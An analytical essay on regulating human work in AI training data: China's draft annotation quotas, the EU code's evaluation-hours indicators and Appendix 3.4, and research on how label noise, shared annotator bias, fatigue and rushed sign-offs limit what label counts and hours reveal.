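Suppose a developer has 10,000 safety entries and 70,000 functional ones, so safety entries make up 12.5% of the total. It can raise that share to 30% by adding 20,000 safety entries. It can also reach 30% without any new safety work, by keeping only about 23,300 functional entries and deleting the others or moving them to a different dataset. If it does add safety entries, the easiest to write are questions like the one about the red light, which a half-trained model may already answer well. Thousands of variations on that question would raise the share but teach the model almost nothing.

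One advantage of a required share over a fixed minimum is that the number of safety entries it requires grows with the amount of training data, so a large developer can't comply with a number that would be more than enough for a small one.

It is doubtful whether the 30% share would apply to preference labels. The clause refers to fine-tuning annotation, in which people write or mark up the answers the model should learn to give. The draft defines rating and ranking several answers as a separate category. On that reading, a developer could meet the target without collecting any safety comparisons.

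The 5% limit is a better kind of target because it measures faults in the annotations and cannot be met by adding more annotations of the same quality. Its weakness is that the organization that annotates the data also checks it. In a batch of 10,000 safety entries, 500 faults are allowed, and one more makes the whole batch unusable. A reviewer who has found 495 knows that six more would lose the employer the batch, and so has a reason to overlook them. The limit would work better if someone with no stake in the result counted the faults.

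The draft includes checks of that sort. Testers would choose annotators at random, question them about the rules and typical risks, and review the work they had done. They would also manually sample annotations and calculate how many pass. Unlike the annotation checks in the general standard, these checks test judgment. But the draft doesn't specify the size of either sample, so a tester could satisfy it with a handful of annotators and a few dozen annotations.

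China issued the final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), in April 2025, and it took effect on the same day as the general standard. It is unclear whether either percentage survived, because CSET had not found a public copy of the full final text when it published its translation of the draft in October 2025. The drafters did reorganize the document. For instance, the chapter on annotators now has a section on assigning tasks where the draft had one on selecting people. The annotation clauses of the general standard contain neither figure. Without the final text, both percentages are best treated as proposals from 2024 rather than current requirements.

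### Legal force and political aims

The letters GB/T mark a recommended national standard. Lin's news article *事关你我!今日起一批国家标准实施* describes several other GB/T standards this way. A recommended standard does not bind a company as a statute does, even if its clauses use the word "shall". It gains force when a law refers to it or officials rely on it.

Xu and Liu (2025), in *The Dilemma and Breakthrough in Developing a Data Security Regulatory System*, find that Chinese lawmakers are still cautious about citing standards in data security laws, and that the standards need stronger application and supervision. Xu and Liu want the laws to cite existing standards directly.

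The general standard still matters in practice because of filing, the procedure by which certain AI services register with the authorities. According to its introduction, the standard supports filing, testing and evaluation, and is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. A developer that needs a successful filing has good reason to follow the standard, whatever its formal status. How much the annotation clauses matter depends on what evidence officials accept.

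In the standard, safety is partly political. An appendix lists 31 risks, and the first eight are listed as violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading false information. The other 23 cover discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of personal rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. CSET notes that safety in the draft annotation standard also includes censoring content that criticizes Communist Party rule or shows China in a bad light.

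This affects what an approved safety label is evidence of. If accuracy means following the instructions as a careful person would, an annotator who prefers a true but unflattering answer about the government may be making an error, and a reviewer who catches it is doing the job well. So even a count that perfectly tracked quality as the regulator defines it could be a poor guide to whether the chatbot is honest. Whether the Chinese rules suffer from a Goodhart effect depends on which of the government's goals is being considered. An approval requirement could work well for keeping out political criticism, which reviewers may recognize at a glance, but badly for catching a subtle medical mistake.

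### Engineering hours in the EU's second draft

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risks", such as helping people build biological weapons. A voluntary code of practice describes how these developers can comply. Independent experts led the drafting, and the European Commission published each version.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, attached key performance indicators to many of its measures. In the announcement, the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), officials described them as preliminary examples. Most of them concerned documents, tests or security controls. One, for instance, set a target that 80% of the evaluations used for the highest level of risk should be state of the art. Three of them counted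 people's time:

| What the indicator counted | Target |
|---|---|
| Engineering hours spent on elicitation for evaluations at the highest levels of risk, compared with the company's largest internal non-safety project | 75% |
| The same for lower levels of risk | 33% |
| Staff hours spent on exploratory safety research, as a share of all research hours | 10% |

The target for exploratory research was zero for small and medium-sized companies and for those that release only open-source models. Another indicator counted the organizations with which a developer had shared advice on collecting evidence, with a target of at least ten for larger companies. Sharing advice takes some human effort, but the indicator didn't measure that effort. The draft also required evaluation teams to have suitable qualifications, but it had no indicator for those qualifications.

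Elicitation means bringing out a model's full abilities, for example by giving it tools, trying different instructions or training it further. A model may fail a test of its ability to plan a cyberattack because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave up too soon, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. This is a serious argument for measuring the testers' effort. Comparing it with the effort the company puts into its largest project is a clever way to do so, since companies work hard to get good results from their products.

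The indicator was worded less carefully. It did not specify whether its 75% target was a share of all the work on a company's largest project or only of that project's elicitation work. If the project takes 100,000 engineering hours, including 8,000 for elicitation, the target is 75,000 hours on the first reading and 6,000 on the second. The commitment behind the indicator was to roughly match the elicitation effort spent on leading non-safety projects, which favors the second reading.

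A company could also have lowered the target by splitting its largest project in two, or raised its reported hours by working slowly. If engineers had automated half of their elicitation work, they would have reported half as many hours for the same result. The 10% share had a different problem, because a company has a lot of freedom in what it calls exploratory safety research. No developer ever had to comply with these indicators, so there is no evidence of whether any would have done these things.

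### Why the indicators disappeared

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objects to the hours targets. It argues that committing developers to a percentage of engineering hours could lock in current methods of assessing risk, and that the code should instead encourage new techniques and automated tools for jobs such as large-scale red-teaming. It recommends measures based on outcomes, so that developers can choose the methods that suit the model.

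The point about automation is valid, and any rule that counts hours has to address it. But measures based on outcomes work only if someone measures the outcomes reliably. The same paper opposes requiring developers to report every six months on whether they are following their own safety frameworks. It also objects to giving outside evaluators the time, computing budgets and unrestricted access that the draft called for. If the code had dropped both the hours targets and these checks, the authorities would have had to rely much more on what developers chose to report about themselves.

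The experts drafting the code also had doubts about numerical measures. One of their principles for the second draft was to make measures hard to circumvent, partly by avoiding unnecessary proxies. They also expected the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing AI, to watch for indicators that developers might circumvent. They wrote that an outcome-based approach to safety measures was probably the most effective, because a fixed list could become outdated or even do harm.

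The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, contains no indicators. The experts wrote that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and that nobody should expect indicators in the final version. They had received 336 written submissions on the second draft, and said they aimed for a simpler structure, clearer wording and essential detail in the third. The Commission's announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), also mentions the need to balance clear commitments with the flexibility to adapt as technology changes.

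None of this shows that the indicators would have failed. The drafting plan for the third draft gives no specific reason for removing them. The principle against unnecessary proxies cannot explain the removal by itself, because the second draft contained both that principle and the hours targets. The wish for a shorter, more flexible code and the objections from industry probably both contributed, but the published drafts don't show how much.

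### The final Appendix 3.4

The final version of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from July 2025, still contains two references to countable human input, both in Appendix 3.4. That appendix covers the teams that evaluate models for systemic risks and does not apply to the annotators who make preference labels or the people who review their work.

The first trace is a list of qualifications. An evaluation team has to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question, and the appendix gives three indications of this:

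- a PhD, recognized peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- having designed or developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

These credentials are alternatives, and the appendix calls them indicative, so a developer can argue that someone with none of them is qualified, and the AI Office can presumably argue that someone with a PhD is not. Such credentials may or may not predict good judgment.

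The other trace is a period of time. Teams must have enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix errors, run the tests and analyze the results. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. This measures calendar time rather than the amount of work. In 20 eight-hour business days, one evaluator can work 160 hours and a team of ten can work 1,600. The appendix requires "adequate" staffing but gives no number.

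The 20 days are a rough guide for developers, but because they are an example rather than a legal minimum, allowing that long does not guarantee compliance. If a developer gives its evaluators 20 days but withholds the right version of the model until the nineteenth, they have not had time to do the work competently. A developer may also be able to justify a shorter period, such as 12 days, if that is all it needs for a familiar test on a familiar model.

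The chapter also includes an instruction to interpret its commitments in light of their objective, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. This resembles the purpose clause that *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends for laws in general. The instruction should make it harder for a developer to defend an evaluation that meets the wording but provides no useful information.

Developers have to follow the appendix only in full risk assessments, such as the one before a model goes on the market. Between these assessments, they may use lighter evaluations, including automated ones. They also have to bring in qualified independent evaluators for the full assessment, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find suitable evaluators after a proper search. If they can't find any, they have to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the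 risk is acceptable.

### Records in China, discretion in Europe

The Chinese standard covers the making and checking of training data, while Appendix 3.4 of the EU code covers tests of the model. The standard is recommended and the code is voluntary, but each helps companies satisfy authorities that do have legal powers. Neither sets a minimum number of preference labels or annotator hours. Other jurisdictions may have made different choices.

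These rules still treat human effort in two different ways. China requires a specific act, human approval of each safety item. This rule is easy to apply to many companies. A company cannot skip review for most of its safety data without falsifying records, although its reviewers can approve items without reading them.

The EU code relies on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", and a developer has to explain to the AI Office how it assessed the risks. This makes it harder to pass off work that nobody has read, because officials can ask what the evaluators did and why. But the officials need to know enough to recognize a bad answer, and a developer whose staff are better informed than the regulator's can make a weak evaluation sound convincing.

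The experts who led work on the chapter seem to have been aware of this. In a statement accompanying the final version, they urged the Commission to pay more for technical talent and hire faster. They also supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They expected the chapter's rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, so the safety unit would have at least six people per company. A regulator overseeing hundreds of developers could hardly match that ratio, and would be under much more pressure to go back to counting.

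## The number of preference labels

A regulator could require a minimum number of preference labels, but it would learn little from the total about the quality of the feedback. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained three reward models from the same language model, each on 800,000 preference pairs from a different public forum, with readers' votes as the labels. On RewardBench, a common test on which guessing scores 50%, the model trained on Quora scored 69.0%, the Reddit model 77.0% and the StackExchange model 84.4%.

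### What the count leaves out

A count gives a mistaken label the same weight as a correct one, and it includes copies. A developer can change one word in a question and have the annotator judge the same two answers again, which adds a label but almost no information. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) merged preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and deleted every pair whose conversation and answers exactly matched another's, a check that would miss a one-word change.

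Easy comparisons are harder to spot because annotators judge them quickly and rarely get them wrong. A developer that filled its quota with them could report a high count and high accuracy. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) gives some evidence that models learn less from pairs of answers that differ greatly in quality. A common way to build a training pair is to generate several answers to a question and match the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. As the researchers generated more answers per question, which widens the gap between the two scores, the trained models' performance fluctuated or fell.

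Preference labels can be useful beyond the subject they were collected on. Wang and colleagues found that pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone worked almost as well as pairs from the whole site on RewardBench (83.3% against 84.4%), and slightly better on another test. People who vote on mathematics answers presumably reward correctness and clarity, which are useful in other subjects too. These scores are averages over several kinds of task, though, so the model could still do badly on some subjects.

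A rule would also have to define whose labels count. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions but have no incentive to choose carefully. The company also can't check users' care by mixing in comparisons with known answers, because users write the questions. If these choices counted, a popular chatbot's developer could probably reach almost any minimum without hiring an annotator.

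### The effective number of labels

For random error, a simple formula gives the cost. Suppose a share *p* of careful people would prefer answer A to answer B, and an annotator records the opposite of the careful judgment with probability *e*. The probability that the label favors A is then

$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Without errors, the labels would lean away from an even split by *p* − ½. Errors shrink that lean by the factor 1 − 2*e*. (Cai and Li use the same equation for their users and call the factor attentiveness.) The random scatter in an average of *n* labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the lean stands out from the scatter in proportion to (1 − 2*e*)√*n*. For error-free labels, it stands out in proportion to the square root of their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of labels, the number of error-free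 labels that would carry about as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n(1-2e)^2$$

The quantity (1 − 2*e*)² also appears in formal results about crowd workers and language models. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) proved that the number of workers needed on each task is proportional to 1/*q*, where *q* is the average of (1 − 2*e*)² over the workers. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) gives a guarantee for training on preference labels that holds only when *n*(1 − 2*e*)² exceeds a constant times log *n*.

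| Error rate | What 1,000 labels are worth | Labels needed to match 1,000 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 640 | 1,563 |
| 20% | 360 | 2,778 |
| 30% | 160 | 6,250 |
| 40% | 40 | 25,000 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

An annotator who spends two minutes on each comparison produces 240 labels in a 480-minute shift. If 30% of them are wrong, they are worth 240 × 0.4² ≈ 38 correct labels. At six minutes per comparison, the annotator produces only 80 labels, but if the extra time cuts the error rate to 10%, they are worth 80 × 0.8² ≈ 51 correct labels. In this example, the faster pace triples the number of labels but reduces the information by a quarter.

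The error rates are invented, and the fast pace would be better if the hurried annotator got fewer than about 27% of the labels wrong. A developer can find out which pace is better by measuring errors at both speeds, but a rule that counts labels would give it a reason to choose the fast pace either way.

The formula also shows how much filler weakens a dataset. Elm, the weakest of the four invented developers in the earlier example, had 20,000 labels with 65% accuracy, equivalent to about 1,800 correct ones. After it added 130,000 random clicks to comply with the rule, it had 150,000 labels with 52% accuracy, equivalent to about 240 correct ones. Elm could get back to 1,800 by leaving the clicks out of training, but only if it knew which labels they were.

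### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that errors are random and independent between annotators, and that every comparison has the same risk of error. It also assumes that every comparison is new and that careful people would be almost evenly divided on it. When they largely agree, the formula overstates the labels' value. If 90% of careful people prefer one answer, 100 labels with a 10% error rate are worth about 39 correct ones, not 64.

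Some comparisons are easier to get wrong than others. *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016) extends the theory to tasks of unequal difficulty and finds that the accuracy achievable on a given budget depends on the tasks as well as the workers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preference pairs from Anthropic, and trained reward models on the result. Reversing the clearest 30% of pairs left the models largely able to separate good answers from bad, but reversing the closest 30% nearly destroyed that ability. People are also most likely to mislabel close pairs, so a 30% error rate among real annotators may do more damage than the formula predicts.

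Wu also reversed labels at random and measured the average gap between the reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers. The gap halved when 16% of labels were wrong for a small model and when 33% were wrong for a larger one. The factor 1 − 2*e* equals one half when *e* is 25%, which is between these two figures.

Estimates of real error rates vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software to flag suspicious labels in several public datasets. The software flagged 3.6% of the 28,264 entries in HelpSteer and 39% of the 321,600 in HH-RLHF. If the flagged entries were all wrong and the rest right, HelpSteer would be worth about 24,400 correct labels and HH-RLHF about 15,700, although HH-RLHF is eleven times as large.

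This comparison is rough because a flagged label can be a legitimate minority opinion. But many HH-RLHF labels do seem to be wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of the dataset's labels that a model disagreed with, and a language model trained on the altered data improved more than one trained on the original.

### Biases that annotators share

Suppose 45% of careful people would prefer the longer of two answers, but a liking for length raises the share among a vendor's annotators to 55%. With 100 labels, the majority wrongly favors the longer answer about four times in five. With 1,000 labels, it does so about 999 times in 1,000. The additional labels reduce only the random scatter around 55%, and 55% is the wrong number. In general, if *b* is the shared bias and *p* is now the share of annotators who choose the longer answer, the average squared error in estimating the share of careful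 people is

$$b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

Buying more labels shrinks the second term toward zero but does not change *b*². In this example *b* is 10 percentage points, and after a few hundred labels nearly all the remaining error comes from the bias. Checking whether annotators agree does not reveal the bias, since annotators who share it agree with one another. The developer would need annotators without the bias, better instructions, or a separate measurement of how much length sways them.

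Random label errors can also strengthen a reward model's bias toward longer answers. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half of them were reversed. At that point the labels contained no information about quality, but the model still tended to give longer answers higher scores.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

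Calling a label mistaken or biased assumes that there was a judgment it should have matched. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have no settled preference to record. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion about. The paper proposes testing whether annotators' judgments stay consistent over time, when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, when the answers appear in reverse order, and across questions about the same value.

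The researchers applied the first two tests to existing data. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot answers. *PluriHarms* (2026) contains 100 people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful each of 150 requests is. The researchers compared each person's ratings of identical or very similar items and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%), and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 were (36%). A wider search of PRISM, reported in an appendix, found a rate of about 55%, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs one includes.

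Some of the contradictions are hard to explain as changes of mind. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to the same request worded differently. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent pairs in PRISM with identical questions and answers. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of them and had made one up on the spot in 14. These are the researchers' interpretations, and they examined only inconsistent pairs, so the results don't show how common such ratings are overall.

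They then asked whether inconsistency changes the collective verdict. For each annotator in PluriHarms, they compared the variation in ratings within a theme, such as privacy, with the variation among random selections of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. If inconsistency were only random noise, the two halves should have had similar averages.

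PluriHarms reports that removing highly inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests, but its appendix suggests a smaller effect. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and compared their majority verdicts with those of panels drawn from all annotators. Out of 150 requests, panels from the consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 (11.3%), and panels from the inconsistent half on 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% figure appears to be the sum of these two percentages. If so, removing the inconsistent half would reverse about one verdict in nine. PluriHarms also deliberately includes many borderline requests, on which a small shift can change the majority.

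The measure of inconsistency may also misclassify discerning annotators as inconsistent, since someone who rates mild requests about privacy low and severe ones high will vary a lot within that theme. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering or weighting annotators this way produces a better reward model. Still, the repeated ratings of identical answers show that some labels would have been different on another day, and a count of labels includes those too.

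In Wu's study, fifty participants compared chatbot answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one, and participants did not notice in 91% of these cases. One participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". If a rule required a written reason with every label, those reasons would therefore be weaker evidence of careful judgment than one might hope.

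### Curated and uncurated labels in Skywork-Reward-V2

The Skywork-Reward-V2 project gives the clearest evidence that selecting and correcting labels can matter more than adding them. Its researchers collected 40 million preference pairs, most with machine-written text, and kept 26 million to train eight reward models. The models had up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). The best one outscored every earlier open model on all seven tests the researchers used.

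The selection had two stages. In the first, people checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. Language models then labeled further pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as a guide. The researchers repeatedly trained a reward model, looked for pairs it got wrong, and had people and language models label more pairs like those. The second stage involved no human review. Software extended the selection to tens of millions of pairs by comparing their existing labels with the judgments of reward models and language models.

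The researchers compared data before and after this selection, using an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs barely improved the reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the total, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. A regulator counting labels would have wrongly ranked the uncurated data above the curated data.

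In a later run, the researchers added pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, swapping the preferred and rejected answers, and the average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. The formula accounts for this because (1 − 2*e*)² is the same for an error rate of 80% as for one of 20%, so labels that are usually wrong are still informative if the developer knows to reverse them.

Fewer than 20 human annotators together checked 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. That would total roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs, less than half a percent of the final 26 million, though the paper says only that the number checked was below 500,000. Liu, Zeng and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the improvement to the human work, which guided the much larger volume of automatic labeling.

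How the annotators worked made a large difference. The researchers compared three ways of checking labels, starting from a reward model with an average score of 71.0:

| What the annotators had | Average score afterward | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

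The three sets of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the gain of 0.4 may be due to chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. A legal minimum would count labels from the first and third groups equally, unless the rule excluded labels made with the help of a language model, in which case it would exclude the better ones. Selection by language models without human guidance added only 0.1 points in a related experiment.

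These results come from reward-model tests, many of which have clear right answers, and the annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs. The results are therefore weaker evidence about judgments on which reasonable people differ.

### When more labels help anyway

More labels can still improve a reward model when the errors are mostly random. Wang and colleagues trained models on up to 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, and the models kept getting better at spotting answers with planted mistakes or irrelevant content. The larger models also kept improving on mathematics, coding and factual questions. Tests of subjective preference showed no clear trend. The researchers suspect that those tests favor a richer or longer style, which their models increasingly ignored as training went on.

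Reward models can also tolerate many random labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half the training labels with random ones, and accuracy on RewardBench fell only from 84.3% to 75.7%. However, only about a quarter of the labels were then wrong, because a random label picks the better answer about half the time. With all labels random, accuracy fell to 53.2%, close to guessing. Accuracy held up best on safety questions, perhaps because the better answer is usually obvious, which is encouraging for a regulator concerned mainly with flagrant harms.

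Accuracy can be an insensitive measure, however, because a reward model is counted as correct even when it scores the better answer only slightly higher. In Wu's experiment, reversing 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, although the gap between the scores of good and bad answers had already begun to shrink. A developer that monitored only accuracy might not notice that its labels were getting worse.

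Tolerance also depends on the training method. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that the performance of standard DPO dropped quickly as more labels were wrong, while versions designed for noisy labels held up better. One of these comes from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, the method computes the training penalty 𝓛 for each label both as recorded and reversed, and combines them:

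$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{recorded}} - e\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2e}$$

On average, this correction cancels the effect of the wrong labels. But dividing by 1 − 2*e* also magnifies the random scatter, so the correction cannot recover the information lost to the errors. At an error rate of 50%, the denominator is zero and the labels carry no information. The correction also requires the developer to know the error rate and assumes that it is the same for every comparison.

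Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much additional labels are worth when conditions are good. A large reward model stood in for the annotators, and the researchers increased the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 by adding new prompts. They used each trained reward model to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the greatest improvement it achieved. The improvement closely followed the curve

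$$\text{gain} \approx a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

The pattern held when noise changed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was slightly worse. More labels always helped, but by less and less. If *a* is zero, as in the simplest version of the theory, doubling the number of labels from 100,000 to 200,000 raises the gain by about 3%.

By the same calculation, 100,000 labels with a 30% random error rate are equivalent to 16,000 correct ones, but the gain falls by only about 8%. A developer could reasonably conclude that careful annotation is not worth much extra money. That conclusion requires errors that are independent of one another. Aouad and colleagues generated theirs that way, and they name a test with real human preferences as a next step. Even with independent errors, a regulator that raised a minimum from 100,000 careful labels to 200,000 would double the developer's annotation bill to increase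 the gain by that 3%.

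## Hours worked and reviews signed off

A regulator that learns little from label totals could require something closer to supervision, such as a minimum number of paid hours or a second person's approval of every label. Payroll records and approval logs can show that the work took place, but not that anyone did it attentively.

### 28.8 seconds per item

Suppose a developer has 100,000 safety items, and a rule requires one human approval for each, as China's general standard does. If 20 reviewers share the work over five eight-hour days, they have 800 hours in total, or 28.8 seconds per item without breaks. A reviewer who reads 250 words a minute can read 120 words in that time, which is enough for a one-line question and a short answer but not for several paragraphs about drug interactions.

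*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports how long 21 people took to judge chatbot answers. Each person judged 100 items for harmlessness and another 100 for helpfulness. Excluding long pauses, the median time per item was 48 seconds for harmlessness and 47 for helpfulness, and the means were 56 and 57. At the mean for harmlessness, the 20 reviewers would need almost ten working days instead of five. The evaluators also explained their reasoning aloud afterward, which brought the total for a harmlessness item to about six minutes. At that pace the job would take 63 working days. Checking someone else's label may be quicker than making one, so 28.8 seconds per review is not absurd, but it leaves little time for a hard case.

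At the end of the week, the developer has a file with 100,000 rows, each containing an item number, a reviewer's name and an approval. The file looks the same whether the reviewers read everything or nothing. If it also records the time of each click, the developer can identify a reviewer who approved all 5,000 of their items in ten minutes, but not one who clicked every 29 seconds without reading the items.

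An inspector who counts rejections instead of hours or sign-offs may still be unable to tell whether reviewers read the items. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 items are bad. Reviewers who read carefully and make no mistakes will reject those 2,000. Reviewers who read nothing and reject every fiftieth item will also reject 2,000, but only about 40 of them will be bad. The other 1,960 bad items will be signed off and used in training. A file with no rejections is also ambiguous, because the reviewers may have read nothing or the annotators may have done good work.

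Counting hours and counting approvals create opposite incentives. A reviewer who has to approve 5,000 items by Friday will hurry, while one who has to fill 40 hours has no reason to. A rule could require both 800 hours and 100,000 approvals, which would set the average time per item, but a reviewer could still approve the day's 1,000 items before lunch and spend the afternoon waiting.

### Fatigue and time pressure

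Payroll records also count the last hour of a long job the same as the first. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for signs of fatigue in three annotators who labeled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. It measured "autopilot" by how many times in a row an annotator gave the same label. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. Runs of five or more also became more common, mainly for two annotators, in the batches where agreement between annotators fell most steeply.

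Three people are too few to show how common this is, and runs could lengthen because similar texts happen to appear together. Run length is even less useful for approvals. If 98% of items deserve approval, an attentive reviewer's runs of approvals will average about 50 items, so a long run isn't evidence of inattention.

Ghafouri and colleagues, cited earlier on inconsistent annotators, warn that time pressure may lead people to judge by superficial features. They advise developers to set realistic times, check unusually fast answers, and avoid pay schemes that penalize careful thought. They also note that a form that requires a rating hides the annotator's doubts. A form that offers only "approve" or "reject" hides a reviewer's doubts in the same way. This advice is sensible, but it does not come from an experiment with time limits. *PERSONAJUDGE* reports how long people took, but not how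 many more mistakes they would make in half the time.

### Rater-state bias

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that annotators under sustained strain may all start to favor the same kind of answer. For example, someone who has spent hours reading about abuse and self-harm might come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort over answers that soon turn to practical help. Collecting more labels would help if fatigue only made them noisier, but more labels from annotators under the same strain would not remove a bias they share.

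They use "rater" for annotator and define three terms. A *rater state shift* is a systematic, lasting change in an annotator's condition, including mood and attention, under the conditions of the work. It becomes a *rater state confound* when the label reflects that condition instead of a stable judgment of the answers. They call the effect *correlated rater state bias* if it is correlated across annotators.

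Annotators might carry the strain over from another job for the same vendor, such as labeling violent content, or the comparisons themselves might be distressing. If the strain comes from earlier work, labels should vary with an annotator's previous assignments. If it comes from the comparisons, labels should drift within a session as the share of distressing prompts rises.

Let *p*₀ be the probability that an unstrained annotator prefers the more comforting answer. If a share *f* of the labels comes from strained annotators, and strain raises the probability by *δ*, the reward model learns from an average of

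$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

With *f* at 20% and *δ* at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions will not remove this 3-point shift. To fit the shifted labels, a reward model has to score the comforting answer about 0.12 higher than the other.

The last stage of training can magnify this. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of the comforting answer over the other by exp(0.12/*λ*), where *λ* is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. If *λ* were 0.1 (an invented value), those odds would more than triple.

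Shared conditions also reduce the amount of independent information. For *N* annotators in equal groups of *n*, with one label each and a correlation *ρ* within groups, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey research:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

A thousand annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within a group, provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. The correlation makes the average less precise but doesn't change the 3-point shift. A rule that counts hours would credit all thousand annotators in full.

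All these values are illustrative. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, with little from preference ranking.

The framework includes two sets of measurements. The first uses annotators' records: the share of distressing prompts in their recent work, session length, gaps between judgments, and sudden changes in labeling patterns around events such as new instructions. If labels stay stable after the analyst accounts for topic, model version and changes in instructions, the hypothesis becomes less plausible.

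The second set needs only the finished model. Testers would give it 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts, and borderline safety matters such as suicidal thoughts, and collect at least five answers to each. Software would then measure features such as how often answers validate the user's feelings, how early they do so, and how much they validate compared with redirecting the user toward help. The hypothesis predicts that the comforting pattern will be strongest on distressing prompts. Under the framework's simplified assumption, training for a generally warm tone would raise warmth about equally across all prompts.

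Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested the hypothesis on annotators. They plan a pilot on three successive versions of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, to check whether their measurements are reliable and can distinguish the kinds of prompt. Even a positive result would not show that strained annotators caused the pattern, since a company may make its chatbot comforting on purpose. The hypothesis most directly predicts that annotators' preference for validating answers grows with their cumulative exposure to distressing content. Testing this requires annotators' records, which developers and vendors keep private.

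A regulator that can demand those records could therefore learn more from them than from the hours worked. The developer's ordinary checks might miss the bias, because the reward model will appear accurate if the developer tests it against more labels from the same strained workforce.

### Approving AI-drafted work

Reviewers increasingly check labels and text that a machine has drafted, which carries a long-standing risk that they will miss the machine's mistakes. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems that an automated system had missed. Error rates reached about 55% even when the pilots had the information they needed to catch the mistake. The article also argues that people gradually lose the ability to check a task once a machine does it for them.

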